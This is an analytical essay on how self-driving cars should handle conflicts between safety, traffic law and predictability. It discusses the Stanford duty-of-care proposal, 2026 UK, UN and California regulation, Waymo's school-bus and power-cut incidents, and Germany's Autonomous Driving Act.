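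This claim is too strong if "theory" means a general account such as utilitarianism or Rawls's, because a designer can make some choices without knowing which account is right. For example, a third position that gave the cyclist a risk of 2 and the occupant a risk of 0.5 would be safer for both of them than either A or B. Where people's interests conflict, a designer can use judgments about pairs of positions to set the balance between total risk and equality, much as annotators' preferences can be used to correct a ranking of rules.

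However, people's judgments alone can't settle how to share out risk. Somebody has to decide what counts as harm, whether to ask about total risk or each person's share, and how much say cyclists should have when most of the people answering are drivers. The cyclist who bears a risk of 4 so that the occupant can bear 1 is also entitled to a reason. "Most people put the car there" isn't one, just as "most drivers do it" didn't justify failing to yield to the pedestrian. A better reason might be that she bears no more than some agreed maximum, or that she gets extra room because the occupant gains from the trip and she doesn't. Either would be a principle about fair risk, though much narrower than a moral theory.

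A bottom-up designer therefore needs some principles of this kind, and she can test them against cases before committing to them. She could run several rules for sharing risk on the same recorded scenes and pick out the scenes where the rules choose different trajectories. She would then show those scenes to cyclists, drivers and regulators, with the risk to each person in the scene written next to each option.

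## Predictability and permission to depart from a rule

A self-driving car can be predictable to a cyclist, its engineers or a regulator without being predictable to the other two. A cyclist who hears the car slow down behind her has a few seconds to judge whether it will pass, and only her experience of other cars to go on. The engineers need to know, before the car carries anyone, what it will do in every kind of situation it may meet. A regulator has to decide beforehand whether to allow it on the road, and afterwards whether it broke a rule.

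Suppose a self-driving car that never crosses a solid line comes up behind a van parked in its lane. Engineers can test whether it follows the rule by checking where its wheels go, and a regulator can do the same from a video. The driver behind may still predict the car wrongly, because most people would wait for a gap and go round the van. She expects the car to do the same and may start to move with it. If 90% of human drivers go round and she guesses that every car will, she is right 90% of the time. Once a tenth of cars are self-driving cars that never cross, and she can't tell which they are, the same guess is right only 81% of the time. If she can recognise them and knows their rule, she is right 91% of the time, slightly more often than before they arrived.

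So the fixed rule surprises people mainly when they mistake the car for an ordinary one. Lamps that identify self-driving cars could help, and the United Nations forum that writes vehicle standards discussed them in March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). But drivers would still have to learn the rule, which might differ between companies.

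A car trained on recordings of local drivers would probably go round the van as they do. This wouldn't surprise the driver behind, but the car's engineers couldn't list the conditions under which it would do so. Engineers can also know more than regulators. If a car may cross the line only when 200 metres of road are visibly empty, its engineers can look up the distance the software measured, while a police officer at the roadside sees only that the car crossed.

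### Are context-sensitive rules less predictable?

Someone who prefers fixed rules might argue as follows:

1. To predict what a car will do, a person has to know its rule and whether the rule's conditions hold.
2. A context-sensitive rule has more conditions than a fixed one.
3. Each condition gives the person another chance to be wrong.
4. So a car with context-sensitive rules is harder to predict.

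Premise 1 is true of engineers, but road users rarely know any car's rules and instead go by what cars usually do. If drivers in a town normally go round a parked van when the road ahead is clear, a car with that exception matches road users' expectations better than one without it. Suryana and colleagues mention a guideline called roadmanship, which emphasises driving that others can anticipate, like that of a careful and competent human driver.

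Premise 2 is true of rules as engineers write them, but some traffic laws are less fixed. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) points out that the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model for American state laws, tells drivers to stay in one lane "as nearly as practicable". A Texas court ruled in 2016 that a driver may leave the lane to some degree to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane. A Florida court, however, applied a rule about parking within 12 inches of the kerb literally. A programmed rule of "never leave the lane" is often stricter than the law. When the lane is blocked, someone still has to decide what the car does next. That may be a remote operator, whose decision is no easier to predict.

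Whether premise 3 holds depends on how well the person can judge whether the condition is met. Suppose a car passes a cyclist only when it has a clear view of at least 200 metres, and on a winding road the view is equally likely to be any distance up to 400 metres. Engineers who know that the sensors are accurate to within 10 metres will be unsure what the car will do when the view is between 190 and 210 metres, which happens one time in 20. An oncoming driver who judges distances to within 40 metres will be unsure between 160 and 240 metres, or one time in five. If the rule also depends on the car's estimate of how slippery the road is, the driver may have no idea what the car will do.

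D'Amato and colleagues propose safety distances that can change with speed, weather, road surface and the type of road user. They still call the distances deterministic, because the same inputs always give the same distance, which an engineer can calculate exactly. Adding conditions gives engineers more to check. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, which a computer can check quickly, though they are a lot for a regulator to read.

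The conclusion is therefore too general. Extra conditions make a car harder to predict when road users can't see them or don't expect them to matter. If drivers already respond to those conditions, the context-sensitive rule is more predictable.

### What engineers can check in advance

With ranked rules, the scores of the available trajectories determine which one the planner takes. If clearance ranks first, engineers can prove that the car never gives up clearance to save time when a trajectory with full clearance is available. The proof assumes that the planner generated such a trajectory and that the sensors measured the gap correctly. If the car does something odd, engineers can check its log of scores to find which rule decided the choice of trajectory.

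Engineers can also check every case a principle drawn from judged cases covers, at least on paper. For example, a short program can try the invented principle about a cyclist's safety and a passenger's time on all 81 combinations of score differences. The principle never recommends both actions, and it recommends neither in nine combinations, where the two actions differ by no more than one point on each duty. Engineers can also trace a decision back to the judged cases behind it. But they can't prove that the car will score a new scene as the judges would have.

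A network trained on recordings has no such list, so engineers mostly have to test it. If the car completes 3,000 independent simulated approaches to a crosswalk without a failure, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 approaches. A fleet that makes two million approaches a day could still fail almost 2,000 times a day. Lowering the limit to one in 10 million takes 30 million approaches without a failure, and engineers may have to start again after retraining the network. The simulated approaches must also resemble real ones. An explanation generated by the network is useful only if it matches what produced the action, and NVIDIA's results with Alpamayo suggest that engineers can't assume it does.

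Engineers can add a layer of written rules that blocks certain trajectories, such as any that cross a solid line. They can then prove that the planner won't choose to cross the line, but they still have to test how the car drives on its own side. The layer also needs a rule for emergencies, because a car that can never cross the line can't swerve over it to save someone's life.

### The Stanford proposal

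D'Amato and colleagues, who include the Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes, base their answer on duties that drivers already have. They regard driving as a social contract made up of the traffic code, the wider duty of care and court decisions about both. In *How Duty of Care Defines Society's Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, Gerdes describes the duty of care as acting reasonably, keeping a lookout and controlling the car's speed and motion.

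American law sometimes excuses a driver who breaks the traffic code out of necessity. In Florida, the driver must reasonably believe that there is an emergency, and must not have caused it intentionally. The emergency must threaten significant and imminent harm, the driver must have no other reasonable way to avoid that harm, and the harm avoided must outweigh the harm done. In a California case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, the judge wrote that nobody can be expected to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code".

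D'Amato and colleagues turn these ideas into principles for the planner:

- The car owes a duty of care to every road user, and may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
- It may break a traffic rule only to avoid or lessen an imminent collision. There must be no lawful way to avoid the collision, obeying the rule must lead to greater harm, and the manoeuvre must not breach the duty of care to anyone else.
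- In all other cases, it obeys explicit traffic rules.
- Where a rule calls for judgment, it may choose a manoeuvre that helps traffic move, as long as the risk isn't unreasonable.

"Harm" in the second principle means a collision of any severity, so the car doesn't compare injuries.

To apply the principles, the planner uses three nested boundaries around the car. The ride-comfort envelope is the outermost, and anyone who comes inside it may force the car to brake or steer uncomfortably. The duty-of-care envelope marks the smallest gap that counts as reasonable care. The collision envelope lies at the car's surface, or slightly outside it to allow for measurement errors. If the car can't meet all its requirements, it gives up comfort first. When a cyclist swerves inside the duty-of-care envelope, the car must restore the gap within a reasonable time without breaking the traffic code. It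 may break the code only if it predicts that the cyclist will enter the collision envelope. Even then, it must predict that by the end of the manoeuvre it will be driving lawfully again or have reached a safe state.

In the main example, a pedestrian steps out in front of a car on a road with a double yellow line, and the car is too close to stop. If the opposite lane is empty, the car crosses the line. If a vehicle is coming, the car stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can, even though it will hit the pedestrian.

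The verdict about the oncoming vehicle is hard to accept in some cases. Suppose leaving its lane would bring the car three metres closer to that vehicle than reasonable care allows, with a 1% chance of a collision, while staying would certainly hit the pedestrian. The car must still stay in its lane, because the proposal forbids it to breach one person's protection for the sake of another. D'Amato and colleagues admit that their principles don't guarantee the best outcome, but people outside the original conflict can rely on the car not to involve them in it.

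D'Amato and colleagues warn that too large a duty-of-care envelope takes away chances to avoid a crash, and they consider the safe following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety considerably larger than the legal duty requires. But the law doesn't give the right size in metres. Developers who choose it have to decide how much risk to the oncoming driver is reasonable when a pedestrian's life is at stake, although D'Amato and colleagues believe that developers can manage without "endless philosophical debate". Gerdes also wants to leave developers some freedom, so two companies' cars could respond differently to the same pedestrian.

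### The case for strict compliance

Outside emergencies, D'Amato and colleagues find no legal justification for exceeding an absolute speed limit just because human drivers routinely do. If self-driving cars obey the traffic code, lawmakers can change how whole fleets drive by changing the code, which they can't do with human drivers. They argue that a company that thinks a rule is pointless should raise it with regulators, where the public can take part, instead of deciding for itself which laws its cars will follow. They accept that cars that obey the code may get around less easily than human drivers.

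One could go further and reject even the exception for emergencies, because a car has only a fraction of a second and imperfect sensors, while a jury considering a claim of necessity has plenty of time and evidence. Whether the exception makes a fleet safer depends on how often its cars cross the line because of a false alarm. Suppose that in 10 million miles a fleet meets one real emergency in which crossing prevents a collision, and crosses 10 times because of false alarms. If one check in 1,000 misses an oncoming vehicle, the false alarms cause 0.01 swerves into a vehicle's path for each collision prevented, so the exception is clearly worthwhile. With 10,000 false alarms, there would be 10 such swerves for each collision prevented, and the fleet would be safer if it never crossed.

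This is a good reason to withhold the exception from a car with poor sensing, but it gets weaker as sensing improves. The exception's usefulness also depends on speed. A car travelling at 50 km/h that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 21 metres to stop. If it can accelerate sideways at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 18 metres to move two metres to the side. Swerving can therefore prevent a collision that braking can't only if a person appears between 18 and 21 metres ahead. At 80 km/h, this range widens to between 29 and 46 metres.

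### Back to the cyclist

Under both the strict view and the Stanford proposal, the car in the original cyclist scenario stays behind the cyclist even though the opposite lane is empty. She is riding steadily, nobody is about to be hit, and the double line is an explicit rule. In the Stanford HAI interview *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, Gerdes accepts crossing a double yellow line to avoid hitting a bicycle when there is no oncoming traffic. He thinks the car then violates the traffic code without breaking the law, because the law as a whole allows the crossing.

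The table below compares both views with Suryana and colleagues' guidelines, which let a car depart from the law for practical reasons if it fully maintains safety.

| Situation | Never break a rule | D'Amato and colleagues | Suryana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist rides steadily, opposite lane empty | Follow | Follow | Cross if safe |
| Cyclist falls, car can't stop, opposite lane empty | Brake in lane | Cross | Cross |
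| Cyclist falls, car can't stop, vehicle coming | Brake in lane | Brake in lane | Unclear |
| Parked van, law allows crossing to pass obstructions | Cross | Cross | Cross |

D'Amato and colleagues give a double-parked vehicle as an example of what a car may treat as an obstruction. Whether a slow cyclist counts is less clear. If the wording of the local law could reasonably cover her, their principle about judgment would let the car pass when the risk was acceptable. A car could therefore wait behind her in one state and overtake her in another, even if the danger were the same.

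Of the three positions, Suryana and colleagues' guidelines are the hardest to verify, because engineers would have to define when a delay justifies breaking the law. For a driver stuck behind the car, though, they may still be the most predictable. Under the Stanford proposal, engineers have a definite trigger, a predicted collision, and oncoming drivers have good reason to trust that the car will stay on its side. But the passenger on her way to a meeting is delayed by five minutes, and so is everyone queuing behind. That delay seems reasonable where the line marks a real danger. Where it doesn't, it is better to change the line or the law, as D'Amato and colleagues suggest, though this could take years.

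### The law in late 2026

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a Statement of Safety Principles to guide its decisions about which self-driving cars to authorise. The principles must aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. The Department for Transport published a draft for consultation on 17 June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). A minister's letter to Parliament, summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026), gives late 2027 as the expected date for the full regulatory framework.

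The Department for Transport considers "careful and competent" a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. It found no agreed definition of the phrase, and it rejected a numerical crash target partly because Britain has too few self-driving cars to test such a target. The draft instead describes behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete benchmark for automated lane keeping: a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

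Two of the draft's ten principles are that cars should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, and that they should behave in ways that other road users understand. The draft doesn't rank them. Suppose a car is behind a cyclist doing 12 mph on a British road with a solid line. If drivers may cross the line only to pass cyclists travelling below 10 mph, as one of the experts indicated, the law requires the car to wait, though people behind may expect it to pass. The draft also has no explicit exception for emergencies, but it calls for "contextually appropriate action" to avoid harm. If a company uses data from human drivers, those drivers should be unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, which would rule out recordings of rolling stops as a benchmark. The Department for Transport left explainability out of the principles because it thinks other parts of the system can handle explainability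 better.

The United Nations forum approved global rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Under these rules, a car must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and its manufacturer must show in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads that the car obeys traffic rules (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules rely more on monitoring and a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough) than on pass-or-fail tests. This gives regulators more information, but they have to judge the manufacturer's argument as well as the car's behaviour.

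Earlier UN guidelines used models of a competent and careful driver to test cars in situations such as another vehicle cutting in. Suryana and colleagues point out that everyone benefits if the car handles those situations well. A car could therefore outperform the model driver without showing that it treats a cyclist fairly when her interests conflict with the passenger's. Britain's proposed guidance would have manufacturers explain how they apply the "competent and careful" standard (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). They could compare the car with a reference driver or assess its behaviour.

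The new rules take two legal forms. One is a global technical regulation, which countries have to write into their own law before it has any effect, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) explains. The other is UN Regulation No. 185. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to governments on 30 July 2026, and it will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It therefore can't enter into force before the end of January 2027, although UN News expected the rules to do so in about a month.

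California has gone furthest in dealing with individual violations. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Since 1 July, a police officer who sees a driverless car commit an apparent traffic violation can issue a "Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The manufacturer has 72 hours to forward the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer believed the car endangered people (California DMV, *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements*, 2026). A company that misses the deadline can lose its permit. The DMV investigates each notice and decides what the company has to fix, according to The Washington Times (2026).

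The officer doesn't have to decide whether the violation was justified. A car that crosses a double line to get around a fallen cyclist and one that crosses to save five minutes could both receive a notice, and the DMV would then have to tell them apart. A log showing a predicted collision and no lawful way to avoid it would make that much easier.

### Cautious and assertive robotaxis

Around 2015, observers said Google's self-driving cars drove like an overly cautious elderly person, according to WardsAuto's *Autonomous Cars Will Need Ethics, Morals and NASCAR Mode*. One respondent to the British government's call for evidence predicted that human drivers would become more aggressive around self-driving cars that seemed too cautious. A company could respond by making its cars more assertive, for example by having them merge into smaller gaps. This might match what other drivers expect, or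 it might force them to brake.

Before July 2026, driverless cars in California broke traffic rules without getting tickets, according to the Miami Herald (2026). Waymo's cars also illegally passed stopped school buses in Texas. Faulty sensing could explain such violations, so they aren't evidence that a company chose an assertive driving style.

Waymo's safety record doesn't show how people respond to its cars either. The Department for Transport cites research covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than with human drivers. These results are impressive, but they come from a single study by Waymo itself and don't count the times when a pedestrian jumped back or another driver braked to avoid a crash.

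California's new reporting rules cover hard braking and immobilised vehicles as well as collisions. These reports could reveal cars that stop too often, but measuring how often self-driving cars surprise other people requires data on what those people did. Researchers could film self-driving cars merging at the same place before and after a software update and count how often the driver behind brakes hard. If the count rose from 30 to 45 per 1,000 merges in similar traffic, the update would probably have made the cars harder to predict, even if nobody crashed.

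## Coverage of rare and unforeseen situations

Engineers can measure how well self-driving cars merge because the cars merge thousands of times a day. A junction where the traffic lights have failed and a firefighter is waving cars through is too rare to measure this way, though a large fleet will eventually meet one.

### Why traffic records run out

Suppose a designer describes each scene by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether it is raining, whether the traffic lights work and whether a cyclist is ahead. These features have $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, combinations. Suppose also that each feature is unusual in 5% of scenes, independently of the others. Then 99.7% of scenes have at most four unusual features, and only 6,196 combinations have so few. The other 1,042,380 combinations share the remaining 0.26% of scenes. A fleet that recorded 10 million scenes would record about 26,000 scenes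 with these rare combinations, so more than 97% of the rare combinations would never appear.

Even with 99.7% of scenes covered, a car that meets 100 scenes a day would meet a rare combination every three or four days. The features of real scenes also aren't independent. A power cut, for example, turns off the lights, crowds the streets and brings out police to direct traffic, all at many junctions at once.

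A designer doesn't need a recording of every combination, because a rule with three conditions applies whatever the values of the other 17 features and so covers 131,072 combinations. Written rules can cover far more scenes than the ones they came from, but a rule fails if a feature it leaves out matters.

Rules can fail in different ways. The car may have no rule for a fire hose lying across the road. Two rules may conflict, as when the car can't give a cyclist enough room without crossing a double line. The car may also apply a rule to a situation the rule wasn't made for, as when a car that rightly goes round parked vans squeezes past an ambulance while the crew is loading a patient.

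Conflicts are the easiest of these to detect, because every available trajectory breaks some rule and this shows in the planner's scores. Driving around the ambulance breaks no rule, so the log shows no violation.

### What a car does by default

A planner with ranked rules always picks a trajectory, even in a scene its designers never imagined, but it ignores any concern that no rule covers. If the planner has no rule against driving over a fire hose, for example, the car will do so rather than stop and lose progress, and may cut off the firefighters' water.

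A principle derived from judged cases sometimes gives no answer, as in the invented example about a cyclist's safety and a passenger's time. The designer can have the car switch to a cautious fallback whenever this happens. But it happens only with combinations of features the principle already includes. If the principle leaves out a feature that matters, such as how steadily the cyclist is riding, it gives an answer anyway.

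A network trained by imitation produces a trajectory for any camera image, and it tends to repeat what drivers did in similar-looking scenes. It might go round the ambulance because most drivers go round parked vans. Engineers need a separate monitor to detect that a scene is unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues want systems that use less sensing and computation in routine driving and more when the risk rises.

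Engineers can also prepare for foreseeable events whose timing is unknown. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, call these "known unknowns". For example, an oncoming vehicle at a junction may yield or turn across the car's path. The planner can prepare a path for each possibility, with the same first stretch, and delay the choice until it can tell what the other vehicle is doing. At 50 km/h, a car braking at 4 metres per second squared needs about 24 metres to stop, so the planner has to choose before the car is that close to the point where the vehicles' paths could cross.

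Zheng and colleagues write the safety requirement in terms of modes. A mode $\sigma$ is a condition such as "view clear" or "view blocked", and each mode has its own set of safe states $\mathcal{X}_{\text{safe},\sigma}$. In simplified form, the car's state $x_k$ at each moment $k$ must satisfy

$$P\left(x_k \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{safe},\sigma_k} \text{ for all } k\right) \ge 1-\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the risk the designer tolerates. When a van blocks the view, the safe set shrinks, and a speed that was safe a moment ago may no longer be. The requirement covers only the modes that a designer has listed, and nobody lists a hose without having thought of hoses. According to Zheng and colleagues, engineers typically manage physical hazards with formal guarantees, but they rely heavily on testing for scenes whose meaning is unfamiliar.

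### School buses and a wrong ranking

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and stay stopped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed that December, gives one reason why the company's cars broke this law. The cars had features to keep them from impeding priority vehicles, including school buses. These features sometimes classified a car waiting for a bus as being in the way, and the car drove on.

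This was a conflict between rules. Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars so that getting out of the way no longer took precedence over waiting for the bus. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

The features for priority vehicles had been in the software for some time, but the behaviour appeared only after a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. A bad ranking can therefore stay harmless until a change elsewhere in the software brings the two rules into conflict. Engineers could look for such rankings by forcing conflicts in simulation, but Censi and colleagues estimated that a full rulebook would have 200 rules, which makes 19,900 possible pairs.

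The remedy didn't end the violations. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

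The car stopped correctly for the bus, but then passed it because a wrong fact made the rule about buses seem not to apply. The findings don't point to a gap in the rules in this case. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so a car that copied the traffic around it would have done no better.

NHTSA has since opened a query into whether the recall worked, because most of the incidents came after the remedy date, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The Albanian outlet Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026) dates the query to 6 November 2026. Investigators will have to establish whether the re-ranking was incomplete or most of the later incidents had other causes, such as the agent's mistake.

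### Stopping to ask in a power cut

When a self-driving car meets a situation it can't handle, stopping to ask a human is an attractive default, because a stationary car won't drive into anyone and a person may recognise what the software can't. This works best when few cars need help at the same time and each can wait where it won't cause harm.

Neither condition held in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars had a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but sometimes requested confirmation first, and the requests backed up. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. The gap was therefore in the rule for requesting confirmation,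 which Waymo had made for a smaller fleet and was now applying in a citywide emergency.

An example with an invented staff of 20 agents shows how quickly such a rule can fail. Each agent answers two requests a minute, so the staff can release 40 cars a minute. On a normal day, 829 cars that each ask once every five hours make about three requests a minute, and agents are nearly always free. In the power cut, each car drives for only 10 minutes between requests. At 40 releases a minute, only about 400 cars can be moving at any time, and the other 430 wait nearly 11 minutes each.

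The fleet size in the example is real. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports Waymo's figures, which show that 829 cars operated in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m. and had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes. In 96% of these, the car eventually drove on without being manually retrieved. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counts at least 63 manual retrievals.

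Some stops seriously hindered the emergency response. One car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire. A city dispatcher spent 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline for first responders, mostly on hold. SFMTA acknowledges that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut, but these incidents are enough to show that stopping is not always the safe choice. The people harmed by a stop may be streets away, and the car has no data about them to include in its scores.

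Where the car stops also matters. During the outage, Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park, which is a better default than waiting in a lane. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so helpers might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the software and the remote agents treat each car separately.

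Waymo's main technical remedy is to tell the whole fleet about regional outages so that cars can cross dark junctions more decisively. One piece of information then replaces thousands of separate requests to agents, but cars may make mistakes that those checks would have caught. Waymo's account doesn't say how often an agent's answer prevents a bad crossing. If it does so at one dark signal in 10,000, asking at all 7,000 would have prevented 0.7 bad crossings on average, which hardly justifies 1,593 long stoppages. If it does so at one in 100, asking would have prevented about 70, and the delays look much more reasonable.

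### Fire crews, floodwater and closed roads

On 8 July 2026 NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers about what NHTSA called a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. In the examples listed in Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026), cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

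These incidents probably have different causes. A car that drives past a flare may have failed to detect it, or may have detected it but had no rule about flares. A car that stops when it sees a fire engine and blocks its way has applied a sensible rule in the wrong situation. Each failure needs a different remedy, so investigators need the car's logs as well as video to identify the cause.

Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that a Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles on a freeway on 6 November 2026, while officers were deliberately slowing traffic so that others could clear debris. Overtaking slow vehicles is normally acceptable on a freeway, so this may be another misapplied rule, though Waymo hadn't explained the car's behaviour when the article appeared.

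When a car obstructs San Francisco's firefighters, they first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, firefighters may have to drive it away themselves. This fallback works in almost any situation, but it takes firefighters away from the emergency. City officials and Waymo agreed at a hearing in March 2026 that the company relies on this fallback too much.

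Companies can also keep cars out of situations the cars handle badly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit. It slowed down but still drove into water it couldn't cross. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 cars, describes an interim remedy that restricts where and when the cars run if flooding is likely on faster roads.

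Such a restriction raises coverage by reducing the number of situations the car must handle, but it doesn't improve how the car handles floods. It is reasonable while engineers work on a permanent fix, and weather forecasts give some warning. A company gets no such warning of a house fire, so it can't keep its cars away from emergency scenes in the same way.

### Tests of common sense

People can pass a driving test without having encountered a fire hose or a citywide power cut, because examiners presume that they have the common sense to cope. De Freitas and colleagues argue in *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* (2021) that the same cannot yet be presumed of self-driving cars. They propose replacing crash dilemmas with difficult but practical traffic situations that reveal how a car behaves, and including these in tests on the rules of the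 road.

Their criteria are that the car's behaviour should be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable. At a dark junction, driving straight through would be unsafe, and waiting for 10 minutes on an empty road would be unreasonable. Creeping forward and braking repeatedly would be uncomfortable for passengers and hard for other drivers to predict. Examiners could repeat the test with small changes to see whether the car treated similar scenes alike, and ask engineers to explain any difference.

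This suits bottom-up designs well, since an examiner can judge the behaviour without agreeing on a moral theory or knowing whether a rule or a network produced it. But the criteria can conflict, as when hard braking is safer but less comfortable, so examiners also need an order of priority. If the tests are published, a company could train its cars on them, and the tests would then stop measuring how the cars handle new situations.

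Testing one car would have missed the worst problem in San Francisco, because a single Waymo car at a dark junction would probably have asked for confirmation, received it within seconds and passed. SFMTA wants companies to test their emergency plans with public agencies in tabletop exercises and, if agencies ask, on the road. An exercise could send hundreds of simulated requests to the real remote staff and measure how long the last car waits.

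### Language models in unfamiliar scenes

A driving record may contain no fire hoses, but a language model's training text includes descriptions of them. From these, the model might infer that firefighters need the water and that a car shouldn't drive over the hose. This is the main reason to expect language models to help with scenes that neither rules nor recordings cover. The model can choose the manoeuvre itself or only warn the planner that something is unusual.

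The evidence so far is mixed. In NVIDIA's own tests, generating explanations helped Alpamayo plan in difficult cases, but those cases came from a dataset and so exclude situations that nobody has recorded. Yoldas and colleagues also found that a vision model can output the right consideration and then choose an action that conflicts with it.

The Austin bus incident suggests a more limited use for language models. A model could answer the question that the car sent to Michigan, and thousands of copies could answer such questions at once, with no queue. But if the model misreads one kind of stop arm, every car that relies on it makes the same mistake, whereas human agents make different ones. A cautious designer could let the model keep a car stopped but not release it. This would have prevented the Austin violation if the model had read the signals correctly, but it would not have shortened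 the queue in San Francisco.

### Does moral theory cover every case?

Advocates of top-down approaches can claim an advantage in rare and unforeseen situations. A utilitarian whose theory ranks every possible outcome doesn't need a rule about fire hoses, because she can compare the expected well-being from each action in any situation.

The ranking is hard to apply in an unfamiliar scene because the car can't reliably predict the outcomes to be ranked. A utilitarian car in Austin that accepted the agent's "No" would also have driven past the bus. In San Francisco, it would have needed the probability that stopping would delay an emergency crew. City dispatch records list three incidents that day in which Waymo cars hindered the fire department, or about one for every 530 long stoppages. No designer had that figure beforehand, and it would be different in another city or a smaller outage.

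The utilitarian can reply that the car should use its best estimates, as people do. The car can then reach a decision, but the estimates come from the same sensors and training data that failed to cover the scene. If the car doesn't recognise a hose, it gives no weight to cutting off the water, and it makes the same decision as it did under the ranked rules.

Theory is more useful to the designers afterwards, when they have the facts and time to think. A utilitarian reviewing the power cut would immediately count the ambulance patient, whom no driving rule mentioned, and would ask how many confirmed crossings one long delay was worth. Engineers could then use these considerations to write a new rule about when cars may stop to ask. The theory covers the case only by helping engineers decide what matters, not by telling the car what to do.

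### Unavoidable crashes and the German Act

Ethical theory's claim to cover every case is most attractive for unavoidable crashes, because records contain few of them and traffic rules mostly concern how to prevent them. The missing facts also matter most in these crashes. Participants in the Moral Machine knew exactly who was on the road and who would die, and *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* notes that the experiment's creators acknowledged this certainty as a limitation.

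Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, describes Germany's Autonomous Driving Act, which came into force in July 2021, as the first comprehensive law of its kind. Section 1e requires each car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the car can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, the system must consider how important each is and give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers human lives, the system may not weight those lives by personal characteristics.

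| Unavoidable choice | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| A pedestrian's life or a parked car | Protect the pedestrian |
| A cyclist's life or a dog's | Protect the cyclist |
| A younger or an older pedestrian's life | Give age no weight |
| One pedestrian's life or four | No express rule |
| A passenger's life or a pedestrian's | No express rule |

The Act works like a short, incomplete ranking. It settles the choices on which people mostly agree, using only facts that a car might have, such as whether something is a person. It doesn't specify whether the number of people at risk matters, so it doesn't resolve the case of the four pedestrians and the wall.

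Kirchmair thinks the gap keeps the Act from being a model for other countries. He argues that the state's duty to protect life, under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, gives minimising harm a prominent role and perhaps even permits sacrificing one life to save more. Without a legal rule, manufacturers will decide, and he cites a Mercedes representative who said the company's cars would put their occupants first.

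He also warns against using criminal law to fill the gap. In 1951 the German lawyer Hans Welzel imagined a railway official who diverts a runaway freight car away from a full passenger train, killing three workers on a siding. Welzel thought the official wasn't culpable. But deciding whether to punish one person after an emergency is different from deciding what a legislature should require of every car in advance, and someone could excuse the official without wanting to program his choice into a fleet.

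Section 1e also covers a situation that will arise far more often, in which a car can continue only by breaking traffic law. The car must then put itself in a minimal-risk state, suggest a manoeuvre to a human supervisor and wait for approval. This is sensible when one car is stuck behind a fallen tree and would have to cross a solid line to pass it. But if a storm brought down trees across a city, the supervisors would face the same kind of queue as Waymo's agents did in San Francisco.
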